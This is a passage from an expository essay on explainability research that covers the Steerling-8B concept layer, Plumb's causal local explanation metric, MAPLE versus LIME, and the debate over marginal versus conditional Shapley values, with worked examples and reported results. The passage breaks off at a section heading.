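Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but say in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that no one knows how to formulate large language models that way. For these models, post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Rudin is one of the paper's ten authors, so she accepts this objection.

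Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to overcome it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which describes Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Their diagnosis, which is close to Rudin's, is that ordinary training rewards a model only for good predictions, so there is no reason for its internal parts to correspond to human ideas, or for it to respond sensibly when somebody blanks out a word. An explanation method that relies on either may fail.

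They define inherent interpretability partly through interventions. The scores must predict how much the output will change before anyone makes the change and runs the model again. (Plumb had earlier proposed a similar test for explanations of single predictions.) In symbols,

$$|\Delta \ell_y-\hat{\Delta}\ell_y|\le \xi$$

Here ℓ*ᵧ* is the raw score the model gives a candidate word *y*. The first term is the change we observe, the second is the change the explanation predicts, and ξ is the error we tolerate. They also require the scored parts to be involved in the computation, training to have covered the kind of change in question, the human labels to be accurate, and the parts to account for a stated share of the output.

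To meet these conditions, the team inserted an extra layer just before the output. It writes the model's internal state as a sum of three things: more than 33,000 labelled concepts, such as "tourism"; about three times as many unlabelled concepts that the model learns for itself; and a remainder. Because the final step is linear, the raw score of each word is a sum as well:

$$\ell_y=\sum_i k_i\,K_i^\top W_y+\sum_j u_j\,U_j^\top W_y+\varepsilon^\top W_y$$

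The number *kᵢ* measures how active labelled concept *i* is, *Kᵢ* is the direction that represents it, and *Wᵧ* holds the output weights for the word *y*. The second sum gives the contributions of the unlabelled concepts in the same way, and ε is the remainder. Suppose "tourism" contributes 1.5 to the raw score of "beach". If we switch that concept off in this layer and hold the other terms fixed, the raw score falls by exactly 1.5, and we know this without having to test it.

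This answers Rudin, since the explanation is part of the computation, but it covers only the last step. Billions of parameters still determine how active each concept is, and the sum doesn't explain how. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. By their measure, the concepts account for 87.6% of the output before the final stage of training, but that figure includes the unlabelled concepts, so the share that a person can read must be smaller.

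For the words in the prompt, they use integrated gradients with a mask token as the baseline. Because the model was trained to fill in masked words, this answers the objection that blanked-out inputs are unlike its training data. But the scores may still not predict the effect of masking a word. In the earlier example of a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the second input a score of zero, yet setting that input to its baseline reduces the output from 1 to 0.

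The team also tried to steer the text by adding a concept's direction to earlier layers. A second language model rated the results on 72 concepts, from 0 to 2. After the main training run, steering made the target concept more prominent than asking for it in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91), but produced much lower-quality text (0.97 against 1.59). The method worked poorly for less common concepts, and roughly a third never became active however strong the steering.

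Madsen and colleagues blame the absence of such pushes from training. After further training that included them, the scores for steered text rose to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. So scores that were exact about switching off a concept in the final layer could still be a poor guide to the effect of pushing the same concept in earlier layers.

The concept layer seems to reduce performance only slightly. In experiments with smaller models, across a thousandfold range of computing power, its effect was small and did not grow with scale, and the measures of interpretability improved as the models got bigger. Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for LLaMA2 7B, 60.0 for LLaMA3 8B and 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B. These are open models of similar size, and all the models compared with Steerling-8B had used 2 to 16 times as much computing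 power. After instruction tuning, on a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 and LLaMA3 8B averaged 55.4.

This shows that a working language model can have interpretable parts by design, but it is weak evidence about the best current models, which are far more capable than any in the comparison.

### Why explanations rarely change practice

A faithful explanation may still be useless. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a saliency map that correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram. If the radiologist had already found the lesion, the map doesn't help her make a diagnosis or decide what to do next. They argue that explanations rarely influence real work because researchers keep inventing methods without settling what the methods are for.

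To support this, they used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. Its answers matched theirs in 88% of 25 spot checks. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. More than half claimed to test faithfulness, while 11% included a study with users.

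They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 71% had used feature attribution, across 16 techniques. More than half had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only 29% because rigorous research supported it. Nearly a quarter had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it, and 44% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation.

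However, 76% of the same people said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, which is in tension with the claim that explanations rarely matter. The authors reply that people with good experiences may have been more likely to take part, and that earlier research found data scientists enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Both replies are plausible, but a survey of 34 people can't settle the matter.

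The position paper is milder than Rudin's. The authors want researchers to say who will use an explanation and what that person can do with it, since a developer can retrain a model and a doctor usually can't. They don't ask anyone to stop explaining black boxes or to pause work on new methods. They think faithfulness is necessary in most cases but not sufficient, and they note that existing tests of it measure different things and can contradict one another.

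They end with a checklist for new papers: a precise goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a concrete use, and a trial with the people who would use the explanation. Refutable claims are particularly hard to make with importance scores. "Salary contributed −15,000" doesn't rule out any result of changing the salary unless somebody also says how the output should respond.

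## Plumb's argument that a local explanation must predict the effect of changing the input

Gregory Plumb wants explanations to make testable predictions. *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) defines a local explanation as a simple function, such as LIME's linear model, that approximates the black box near one input. The function predicts the black box's output for every nearby input, so anyone who can run the black box can change the input slightly and check the prediction.

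Plumb and colleagues call finding a good local explanation a causal question. Causal questions are usually hard, and most models don't capture causes. But a local explanation concerns what causes the model's response, not causes in the data, and the analyst can freely change the input and watch the output. They criticize most researchers for not evaluating explanations this way.

Plumb and his colleagues mean changes to the form, such as typing in a higher salary and leaving the balance alone. The explanation doesn't have to predict what would happen if the applicant got a raise and saved part of it.

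### Zero error and no information

The standard measure compares the explanation with the black box only at the original input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\mathrm{loss}\bigl(\mathrm{exp}_x(x),\ \mathrm{pred}(x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here pred is the black box and exp*ₓ* is the explanation for the input *x* (not the exponential function). The loss is a penalty for disagreement between the two, such as the squared difference, and 𝔼 averages it over inputs.

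A useless explanation can get a perfect result on this measure. Suppose the black box is pred(*x*) = 3*x*, and we want to explain its output at *x* = 2, which is 6. A flat explanation gives 6 for every input. Its error at *x* = 2 is zero, even though it gives the only feature a coefficient of zero.

Plumb and colleagues propose a "causal local explanation metric" instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;x'\sim p_x}\bigl[\mathrm{loss}\bigl(\mathrm{exp}_x(x'),\ \mathrm{pred}(x')\bigr)\bigr]$$

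The explanation is still for *x*, but it now has to predict the output at *x′*, a random point from a distribution *pₓ* centred on *x*. Suppose *x′* has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The flat explanation is wrong by 3(*x′* − 2), so its expected squared error is 9 × 0.25, or 2.25. The explanation 3*x′* has no error on either metric. With a steeper black box, the flat explanation's error would grow on the new metric but stay at zero on the old one.

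LIME wouldn't produce this flat explanation, because it fits its line to many altered copies of the input. The example shows a fault in the test, but doesn't show that existing methods failed it. The new metric also can't test a list of Shapley values directly. A salary score of −15,000 compares the applicant's salary with the average one, so testing it would require an added rule for turning the score into a prediction about other salaries. Researchers have since proved that for some scores no such rule is reliable.

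A good result on the metric also does not imply anything about causes in the world. *Faithful to What?* (2025) points out that measures of this kind show how well an explanation agrees with the model, which may itself be unreliable.

### MAPLE against LIME

The same paper introduces an explanation method, MAPLE, which learns from the data which cases count as nearby. It starts with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort cases into groups, called leaves, by asking a series of questions about their features. Two cases are close if many trees put them in the same leaf. To explain the output at *x*, MAPLE finds the leaf where each tree puts *x*, and gives training case *i* the weight

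$$w_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k:\,i\in L_k}\frac{1}{|L_k|}$$

There are *K* trees, *Lₖ* is the set of training cases that share a leaf with *x* in tree *k*, and |*Lₖ*| is the number of cases in that set. The sum includes only the trees where *Lₖ* contains case *i*. Suppose there are two trees, and our applicant shares a leaf with 4 past applicants in the first and 10 in the second. A past applicant in both leaves gets a weight of ½(¼ + ⅒), or 0.175, while one in only the larger leaf gets 0.05.

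MAPLE then ranks the features by how well they separate the outcomes at the first split of each tree, and keeps the best ones. It fits a linear model to the weighted cases, and the model's coefficients are the explanation. MAPLE can predict outcomes by itself, about as accurately as a random forest, or explain a black box by training on the black box's outputs.

Plumb and colleagues compared it with LIME on eight datasets from the UCI collection, a public archive that researchers often use for such tests. They scaled every variable to a standard deviation of 1, trained a black box (a support vector regression), and drew five nearby points for each test case, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every feature. These are the typical errors on the causal metric, as root mean squares:

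| Dataset | Features | LIME | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autompgs | 8 | 0.282 | 0.150 |
| Happiness | 8 | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Housing | 12 | 0.366 | 0.206 |
| Winequality-red | 12 | 0.295 | 0.204 |
| Day | 15 | 0.242 | 0.170 |
| Music | 70 | 0.326 | 0.304 |
| Communities | 103 | 0.338 | 0.323 |
| Crimes | 103 | 0.183 | 0.232 |

MAPLE did better than LIME on every dataset except Crimes, where the difference wasn't statistically significant. But when the researchers widened the neighbourhood to a standard deviation of 0.25, LIME did significantly better on the three datasets with the most features. MAPLE was still significantly better on four of the others.

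They argue that 0.25 is unreasonably wide for a local explanation when there are many features. Since every feature varies separately, the altered input is typically about 0.7 away from the original with 8 features, but 2.5 away with 103. However, the real cases in a dataset with 103 features are also further apart by the same proportion, so the wider neighbourhood isn't obviously wrong.

A later experiment makes MAPLE's lead look less general. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) used both MAPLE and LIME to explain neural networks in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, at the original standard deviation of 0.1. LIME had the lower mean squared error on Communities (0.11 against 0.31) and on Music.

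They also reported the standard measure, which is the error at the original inputs. For LIME, this was nearly the same as the error at nearby inputs on every dataset. For MAPLE on Communities, the error was 0.16 at the original inputs and 0.31 at nearby ones. So the standard measure can make an explanation look much better than it is, but it often doesn't.

### A zero coefficient next to a step

MAPLE can miss sudden changes in the output. Suppose a credit model gives 20 extra points to anyone who earns at least 50,000, and salary makes no other difference. Our applicant earns 49,000. Nearly all the trees will split the training cases at 50,000, so the people in her leaves all earn less than that. Salary has no effect among those people, so MAPLE gives it a coefficient of zero, even though entering a salary 1,000 higher would get her 20 more points.

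LIME errs differently because its altered copies of the input fall on both sides of the step. It fits a slope through them and so predicts a gradual improvement that doesn't occur.

Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that a zero coefficient in MAPLE can mean either that the feature has no effect or that its effect is abrupt in this way. They suggest looking at the training cases with the most weight. If the applicant's salary is at the edge of the range of salaries in those cases, there is probably a step nearby. If that isn't conclusive, the analyst can vary the salary across its whole range and see whether the set of heavily weighted cases changes smoothly or jumps. On artificial data where only one of five features mattered, the set changed smoothly when the effect was linear and jumped when it was a step. This check is useful, but someone who receives only the coefficients can't do it.

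Whether the causal metric detects the problem depends on how widely the altered salaries vary. If they vary around 49,000 with a standard deviation of 5,000, about 42% of them reach 50,000, and the flat explanation has an expected squared error of 168. If the standard deviation is 300, fewer than one in 2,000 reach 50,000, and the error is about 0.17, which makes the same explanation look nearly perfect.

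### Which inputs count as nearby

This dependence on the neighbourhood is unavoidable. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and a common version of SHAP, all approximate the black box with a linear function. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they use and in how they penalise errors. Han and colleagues also prove that if the black box is more complicated than the explanation, an explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood must be inaccurate in at least one other. An explanation can therefore be the best only for a specified neighbourhood.

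Plumb's metric at least makes people specify this. Similar measures are still in use. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for example, compares explanations with the black-box model at 50,000 points within a fixed radius. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends that people who publish such explanations report how they altered the inputs.

A theoretical argument also supports testing explanations at more than one point. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows the black box down to a simpler set of possible models. They prove that for complicated models, many popular explanations of a single prediction are not informative. For instance, a gradient at one point hardly restricts what a smooth function does elsewhere. The explanation can become informative if the provider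 also guarantees that it holds throughout a region around the point.

The shape of the neighbourhood matters as well as its width. Varying each feature separately, like shuffling a column, can create inputs unlike any real case. Plumb's own group raised this problem. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, a paper he co-wrote, give the example of a model

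$$f(x)=x_1-\beta x_1x_2^2$$

In every real case *x₂* is zero, so the output is simply *x₁*. But if we vary both features with a standard deviation of 1, the best linear explanation gives *x₁* a coefficient of 1 − β. If β is 10, the coefficient is −9. According to this explanation raising *x₁* lowers the output, although it raises the output for every case the model will ever meet. (With a standard deviation of 0.1, the coefficient would be a much more sensible 0.9.)

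Li and colleagues propose a measure that tests explanations only on real cases. It generates explanations for points around a real case and checks how well they predict the output for that case. In the example, this gives *x₁* the correct coefficient of 1.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has a serious weakness, because it does not reflect what the model causally depends on. Suppose a third feature, *x₃*, always equals *x₁* in the data. Then *x₁*, *x₃* and 2*x₃* − *x₁* are all perfect explanations on real cases, even though the model ignores *x₃*. An explanation could therefore do well on this measure and still contain the mistake that Rudin found in the linear model of COMPAS, which gave weight to race because race was correlated with other features.

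If two features always vary together, we can only find out which one a model uses by changing one without the other, which produces an unrealistic input. If we rule out such inputs, we can't answer part of the causal question that the 2018 metric was designed for.

### Better tests for explanations

Plumb criticises how people judge explanations, but he doesn't reject explaining black boxes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021), which Plumb co-wrote, compares explanation methods to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray is good for finding fractures and a heart monitor for finding irregular rhythms, but neither gives a general understanding of the patient's health. Plumb and his co-authors agree with Lipton that researchers make vague claims about what explanations are for. They also accept Rudin's description of explanations as summary statistics, but they want to find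 out when such statistics are useful. They would require inherently interpretable models to pass the same tests of usefulness.

On this view, accuracy at nearby points is only a stand-in for usefulness, and Plumb and colleagues had already tested whether it was a good one. They trained neural networks with an extra penalty for being hard to approximate with a linear model near the training cases. Across several datasets, the penalty cut the error of LIME's explanations by at least 20%, and often by more than half, without making the networks noticeably less accurate.

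They then asked people to raise a predicted house price by a fixed amount, changing one feature at a time and getting a new explanation after each change. The 54 participants whose results they kept needed 8.00 changes on average with the specially trained network and 11.45 with an ordinary one. Twenty-eight found the specially trained network's explanations more useful, and eleven preferred the ordinary network's. This suggests that more accurate explanations help people. But the networks themselves also differed, and the predictions of a network that is closer to linear might be easier to change by a fixed amount even without better explanations.

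In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), Chen, Johnson and colleagues, again including Plumb, kept the models the same and compared explanation methods on particular tasks. In one task, people had to say whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature rose. In another, they had to say whether the training data contained an error, in which some high earners' ages had been replaced with the average age. Twenty people did each task with each kind of explanation.

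| Percentage of correct answers | LIME | SHAP | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the output rise? | 69.4 | 41.4 | 48.6 |
| Do the data contain the error? | 48.0 | 67.4 | 40.7 |

SHAP was no help with the first task, which is close to Plumb's causal question. This isn't surprising, because a positive SHAP score doesn't imply that raising the feature will raise the output. But SHAP was the better method for finding the error in the data when people saw scatter plots of the scores for 1,000 cases, so scores that fail Plumb's test can still be useful for other tasks.

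The researchers also trained a machine-learning model to do each task from the same information. On the first task, it was right 99.7% of the time with LIME, 64.9% with SHAP and 60.3% with no explanation. This suggests that SHAP's explanations added little useful information, while LIME's almost always contained the answer, even though many people failed to find it.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, applied the same standard to methods that look for groups of images on which a classifier does badly. They trained classifiers to have known weaknesses so they could check whether each method found those weaknesses.

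### Removing the people from tennis photographs

The 2019 work excluded images from the causal metric because a small change to one pixel means nothing to a person. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) tested a change that people can understand, removing a whole object from a photograph. When they covered up the people in photographs that showed both a person and a tennis racket, a classifier that detects objects changed its answer about the racket 63% of the time.

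In one of these photographs, the classifier missed the racket once the person was gone, and still reported a racket when the researchers covered the racket and left the person. A saliency map of the photograph could have led someone to conclude that the classifier wasn't relying on the person.

Unaltered photographs also suggest that the classifier relied on people to detect rackets. It detected 86.6% of rackets in photographs with people and only 41.2% in photographs without them. This comparison avoids the concern that the classifier was reacting to the grey box, which makes a photograph unrealistic.

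Plumb and colleagues repeated the test on about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which removing one object changed the classifier's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. The data alone would not have revealed some of these. People appear in 54% of all the photographs and in 54% of those with toothbrushes, so the two are uncorrelated, but the classifier still relied on people to detect toothbrushes. In a separate experiment, they made pairs of objects strongly correlated in the training data, and for 5 of the 13 pairs the classifier showed little sign of using the correlation. Lipton warned that a model may learn associations that aren't causes, and these results show that we also can't tell from the associations in the data which ones a model has learned.

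The researchers then retrained part of the classifier on edited photographs, in which the paired objects no longer went together. Across the 29 pairs, the improvement was small. A standard accuracy score rose from 46.2 to 47.3 on a balanced mix of photographs and fell from 64.1 to 63.7 on ordinary photographs. The method worked much better on a classifier that relied on aeroplanes to tell runways from streets, raising the balanced score from 48.9 to 83.2. In its basic form, the method requires someone to mark the outline of every object in advance, and it only tests for objects that someone thought to mark.

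## The reply that importance scores are causal statements about the model

Plumb wants explanations to predict how a model responds when someone changes the input. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that Shapley values already describe the effects of such changes if researchers choose the right value function. On this view, we can interpret the scores causally without knowing what causes what in the world, so Lipton's worry about confounders doesn't apply.

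### The applicant and her form

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of an object from the algorithm's inputs. An applicant's actual salary is a true feature, and the salary on her form, which is normally the same, is an input. We may not know how the true features affect one another, but we know that the inputs cause the output, because the computer calculates the output from them.

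Let *X̃ⱼ* be a true feature, *Xⱼ* the matching input, and *Y* the model's output (as opposed to the real outcome, such as repayment). The structural causal model is

$$X_j:=\tilde X_j,\qquad Y:=f(X_1,\dots,X_n)$$

Now suppose we set a group of inputs *T* to the values *x_T*. This cuts the arrows from the true features to those inputs but doesn't change the true features themselves. So the remaining inputs, which we can call *R*, still copy their true features, and they vary together exactly as they did before. The output is *f(x_T, X_R)*, and its average is

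$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_T=x_T)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_T,X_R)]=\sum_{x_R}f(x_T,x_R)\,P(X_R=x_R)$$

This is the marginal expectation. The conditional expectation would instead use P(*X_R* = *x_R* | *X_T* = *x_T*), which accounts for the statistical dependence between the features in *T* and the others.

In the lending example, suppose a clerk typed a salary of 75,000 into every applicant's form and left the balances alone. The average balance is 30,000, so the average total would be 75,000 plus five times 30,000, or 225,000. That is the marginal expectation when we know only our applicant's salary. The conditional expectation is the average total among people who actually earn 75,000. They tend to have less in the bank (25,500 on average, if the other influences on balances are unrelated to salary), so their average total is 202,500.

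Each bracket in the Shapley formula is the difference between two such averages. With marginal expectations, this difference is the average effect of setting one more input. The Shapley value averages these effects over all orders in which we could set the inputs, so it is a causal statement about the model, though a complicated one.

Janzing and colleagues therefore think that SHAP should be defined by the marginal expectation, which was originally used only to approximate the conditional one. They wrote the paper partly to dissuade other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately, as some had begun to do.

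### Two features that are always equal

Their main example is a model that ignores one of its inputs:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$$

Both features are 0 in half of all cases and 1 in the other half, and they are always equal. Suppose we want to explain the output for the input (1, 1). The two value functions give:

| What we know | Conditional expectation | Marginal expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 1/2 | 1/2 |
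| Only *x₁* = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only *x₂* = 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

They differ only in the third row. If we observe that *x₂* is 1, we can infer that *x₁* is 1 too, so we expect an output of 1. If we set *x₂* to 1, we learn nothing about *x₁*, and the average output stays at 1/2.

With conditional expectations, whichever feature comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 1/4. With marginal expectations, *x₁* adds 1/2 and *x₂* adds nothing in either order, so the scores are 1/2 and 0.

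Shapley's rule still, in a sense, gives nothing to a player who contributes nothing. Under conditional expectations, *x₂* contributes to the value function because it carries information about *x₁*, even though it doesn't contribute to the model.

Marginal scores therefore avoid the mistake that Rudin found in ProPublica's analysis, at least for an analyst who can run the model. If the model doesn't use race, the marginal score for race is zero, whatever race is correlated with.

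Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical experiments on linear models. They took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. In 1,000 runs with three correlated features, and another 1,000 with ten, marginal scores came closer to the true contribution than conditional scores did. The marginal scores were most accurate for features the model ignored. Results were similar for models trained on randomly chosen measurements from a dataset of 10,299 smartphone recordings of people moving about.

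The two-feature example is a better argument than the experiments, whose results were unsurprising. For a linear model, the marginal Shapley value is exactly the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) also gives this formula. So the experiments measured how far each method was from the marginal Shapley value, and someone who prefers conditional scores would reject that standard.

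The same formula helps answer an objection from Sundararajan and Najmi, who noticed that marginal scores can differ for two inputs that the model treats alike. Suppose a model adds two independent inputs, each either 1 or 2. The first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 10%. When both are 2, their scores are 0.1 and 0.9. Janzing and colleagues think the scores should differ, because they explain why the output differs from the average, and the second input's unusual value accounts for more of that difference.

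### CXPlain and Granger's definition of a cause

Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, call their scores causal for another reason. They use the economist Clive Granger's 1969 definition, under which *x* causes *y* if we can predict *y* better with all the available information than with all of it except *x*. The definition assumes that *x* comes before *y* and that the available information includes every relevant variable.

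Observational data can't confirm these assumptions about the world. A falling barometer helps predict a storm, so it would count as a cause of the storm if the data left out air pressure. But Schwab and Karlen point out that both assumptions hold for a model. The inputs come before the output, and nothing else affects the output as long as the computer works deterministically.

Their score for a feature is the increase in the model's error when they hide that feature, for example by replacing it with zero or with its average:

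$$\Delta\varepsilon_i=\mathrm{loss}\bigl(y,\,f(x\text{ without feature }i)\bigr)-\mathrm{loss}\bigl(y,\,f(x)\bigr)$$

Schwab and Karlen then divide the scores by their sum so they add up to 1. Computing the scores requires the true outcome *y*, which is unknown for a new case, so they train a second neural network to predict the scores from the input alone. They also train several such networks on random resamples of the data and use the disagreement between them to measure uncertainty.

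They tested CXPlain on two image classifiers, one that tells handwritten 8s from 3s and one that tells gorillas from zebras. For each classifier, they masked the highest-scoring pixels in 100 images and measured how much its confidence fell. On the digits, CXPlain did about as well as the best rival, a version of SHAP for neural networks, and on the animals it did better than all its rivals. In one photograph, SHAP and LIME gave some weight to the wall behind a gorilla, while CXPlain gave most of its weight to the gorilla. CXPlain's scores look more sensible, but they may not be more accurate, because the classifier may have been using the wall.

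Schwab and Karlen state that their scores don't indicate causal relationships in the real world. Even as a statement about the model, Granger's sense of "cause" can miss a change in the output, because it concerns accuracy. Suppose the true value is 5, and the model predicts 6 with a feature and 4 without it. The error is 1 either way, so the feature gets a score of zero, although it moved the prediction by 2.

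Hiding one feature at a time also misses causes when any one of them is enough to produce the outcome. If a bank refuses anyone with an unpaid debt or a past bankruptcy, it will refuse an applicant who has both even if we hide one of them. Hiding either feature alone therefore has no effect on the error. A Shapley value would divide the credit between them, because it also includes what each adds when the other is hidden.

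Rudin's objection also applies to the second network. Hiding a feature and rerunning the model is an experiment on the model, but CXPlain's score for a new case is the second network's prediction of the result.

### Pregnant men and teenage grandmothers

The most common objection to marginal expectations is that they depend on inputs that never occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) raises this objection to permutation importance, which also breaks the links between features. If a model includes both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes pregnant men as common as pregnant women. The training data contains no pregnant men, so the model's output for them depends on how that type of model extrapolates.

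Hooker and Mentch used simulated data to test how correlation between features affects importance scores. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five of the features had a weight of 1, and two of those five were strongly correlated with each other. When they trained random forests and neural networks on 2,000 cases and shuffled each column to measure its importance, the correlated pair ranked above the other three features with a weight of 1, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear models trained on the same data gave the right ranking, and so did all three types of model when no features were correlated.

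To find out why, they trained random forests on an outcome that depended only on *x₁*, which was closely correlated with *x₂*. Where data were plentiful, the forests' predictions varied with *x₁* and hardly at all with *x₂*. In the empty regions, where one feature is high and the other low, the predictions varied with both. Shuffling *x₂* moves many cases into those regions, so *x₂* looks important.

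The forest's predictions do change with *x₂* in the empty regions, so the score correctly describes the effect of intervening on the forest's inputs. But it is misleading about why the forest makes its predictions for real cases, which is what most people want to know. Hooker and Mentch recommend shuffling a feature only in ways that preserve its relation to the others, or removing it and retraining the model. Retraining avoids unrealistic inputs, but the resulting score describes a new model.

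*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) extends the objection to Shapley values, whose calculation combines parts of different cases. With handwritten digits, for example, it mixes some pixels from one digit with the remaining pixels from others, producing images unlike anything a person would write. According to the paper, the resulting explanations are often incorrect and can hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive features.

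People can also exploit spliced inputs to manipulate SHAP scores. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but not on spliced ones, so that the scores make the models look fair.

*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) accepts that marginal expectations produce impossible people, such as teenage grandmothers, but suggests that this may not matter if the aim is to recover the model's own decision rule. A regulator, like Freiesleben and colleagues' auditor, may even want to know how the model treats such cases. This argument gives weaker support to a single score that mixes realistic and impossible cases without showing how much each contributed.

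### Kumar's catch-22

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) think that neither choice works and call the decision between them a "catch-22". They object that marginal expectations use unrealistic inputs, which is especially clear when one column is calculated from others. Suppose a dataset contains *x₁*, *x₂* and their product *x₃*. If *x₁* is 2 and *x₂* is 3, then *x₃* must be 6, but a marginal expectation that fixes *x₁* and *x₂* still averages over other values of *x₃*.

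Conditional expectations avoid this but are hard to compute. They require a separate distribution for every group of known features, and with 20 features there are more than a million groups. The analyst has to model how the features are related, and errors in that extra model will affect the scores.

Conditional scores also depend on which features we decide to include. Suppose a model multiplies two independent inputs, *A* and *B*, which both average zero. For *A* = 2 and *B* = 3 the output is 6. Knowing only one input leaves the expected output at zero, so each gets half the credit. Now add a column *C* that is an exact copy of *B* and that the model ignores. Working through Kumar and colleagues' formulas gives:

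| | *A* | *B* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional scores without the copy | 3 | 3 | |
| Conditional scores with the copy | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal scores with the copy | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The copy adds no information and the model's predictions are the same, yet *A* now seems four times as important as *B*. Even the combined score of *B* and its copy has fallen, from 3 to 2. If *B* were a sensitive feature, two auditors could get different results for the same model because only one of them included the copy.

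One proposed repair uses causal knowledge. If we know that *B* causes *C*, we can give *B* all the credit by considering only the orders in which causes come before their effects. But then the scores depend on how much we know about the causes, which Kumar and colleagues regard as a serious limitation. Researchers adopted Shapley values partly because they seemed to follow from a few simple axioms, but the axioms don't remove the need for causal reasoning.

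Some of their objections apply even when the features are independent, which makes the two expectations equal. In the model that multiplies its inputs, each input would also get a score of 3 if the inputs were 60 and 0.1. Kumar and colleagues blame the additivity axiom, which requires that when two games are added together, each player's score in the combined game is the sum of that player's scores in the two games. They argue that the resulting scores suit models that are sums but are not very informative about other models.

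The scores also don't show how to change an input to raise the output. For example, the model *f(x)* = 2 − (*x* − 1)² has an average output of 0 when *x* has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Somebody with *x* = 1 gets an output of 2, so the Shapley value of *x* is +2. An output of 2 is the highest possible, so a higher *x* would lower it, although she might conclude from the score that her above-average *x* helped and that a higher one would help more.

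This example shows a limit of Janzing and colleagues' result. The score of +2 is a correct causal statement, because it is the effect of entering this person's *x* instead of leaving it to vary as usual, but it isn't the effect she wants to know about. The problem gets worse with several features, since the score averages the effects of many different interventions, possibly none of which has an effect of that size.

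People do misread importance scores. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP shows but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for use.

### Conditional scores as a description of the data

Chen and colleagues reply to Kumar that marginal and conditional scores work for different purposes. They call marginal scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data", and illustrate the difference with two experiments.

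They trained a model on records from LendingClub, an online lender, to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with the average applicant's values. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked features by marginal scores than by conditional ones, which sometimes gave high ranks to features the model barely used. As in Janzing and colleagues' experiments, the result was predictable, because for this kind of model marginal scores measure exactly the effect of resetting a feature to its average.

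Chen and colleagues' other experiment concerns scientists who care more about nature than about a particular model. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional scores shared the credit among correlated genes, so they put more of the 40 real causes near the top of the list.

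This is decent evidence that conditional scores can suggest which genes to test. It doesn't show that a gene with a high score is a cause, because sharing credit also raises the scores of genes that are merely correlated with a cause. The simulated response also depended only on genes in the dataset, apart from random noise, so there were no unobserved confounders. An elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, did about as well with marginal scores and took seconds to train, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours.

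Conditional scores can also reveal that a model relies indirectly on something it was never given. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size as inputs. Body mass index got a conditional score even though it wasn't an input, because it is correlated with the inputs. A lender that leaves ethnicity out of its model might want to know if other features are standing in for it. Janzing and colleagues would correctly say that such a score isn't about the model's inputs, but this is a problem only if somebody claims that it is. Chen and colleagues admit that simpler methods, such as checking correlations directly, can find stand-ins too.

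So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. In Freiesleben's terms, marginal scores describe causes within the model, while conditional scores describe associations and are informative about the world only if the model predicts it well. Kumar's other objections still apply, though. Conditional scores change when someone adds a redundant column, and marginal scores depend on how the model extrapolates.

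### A choice to report

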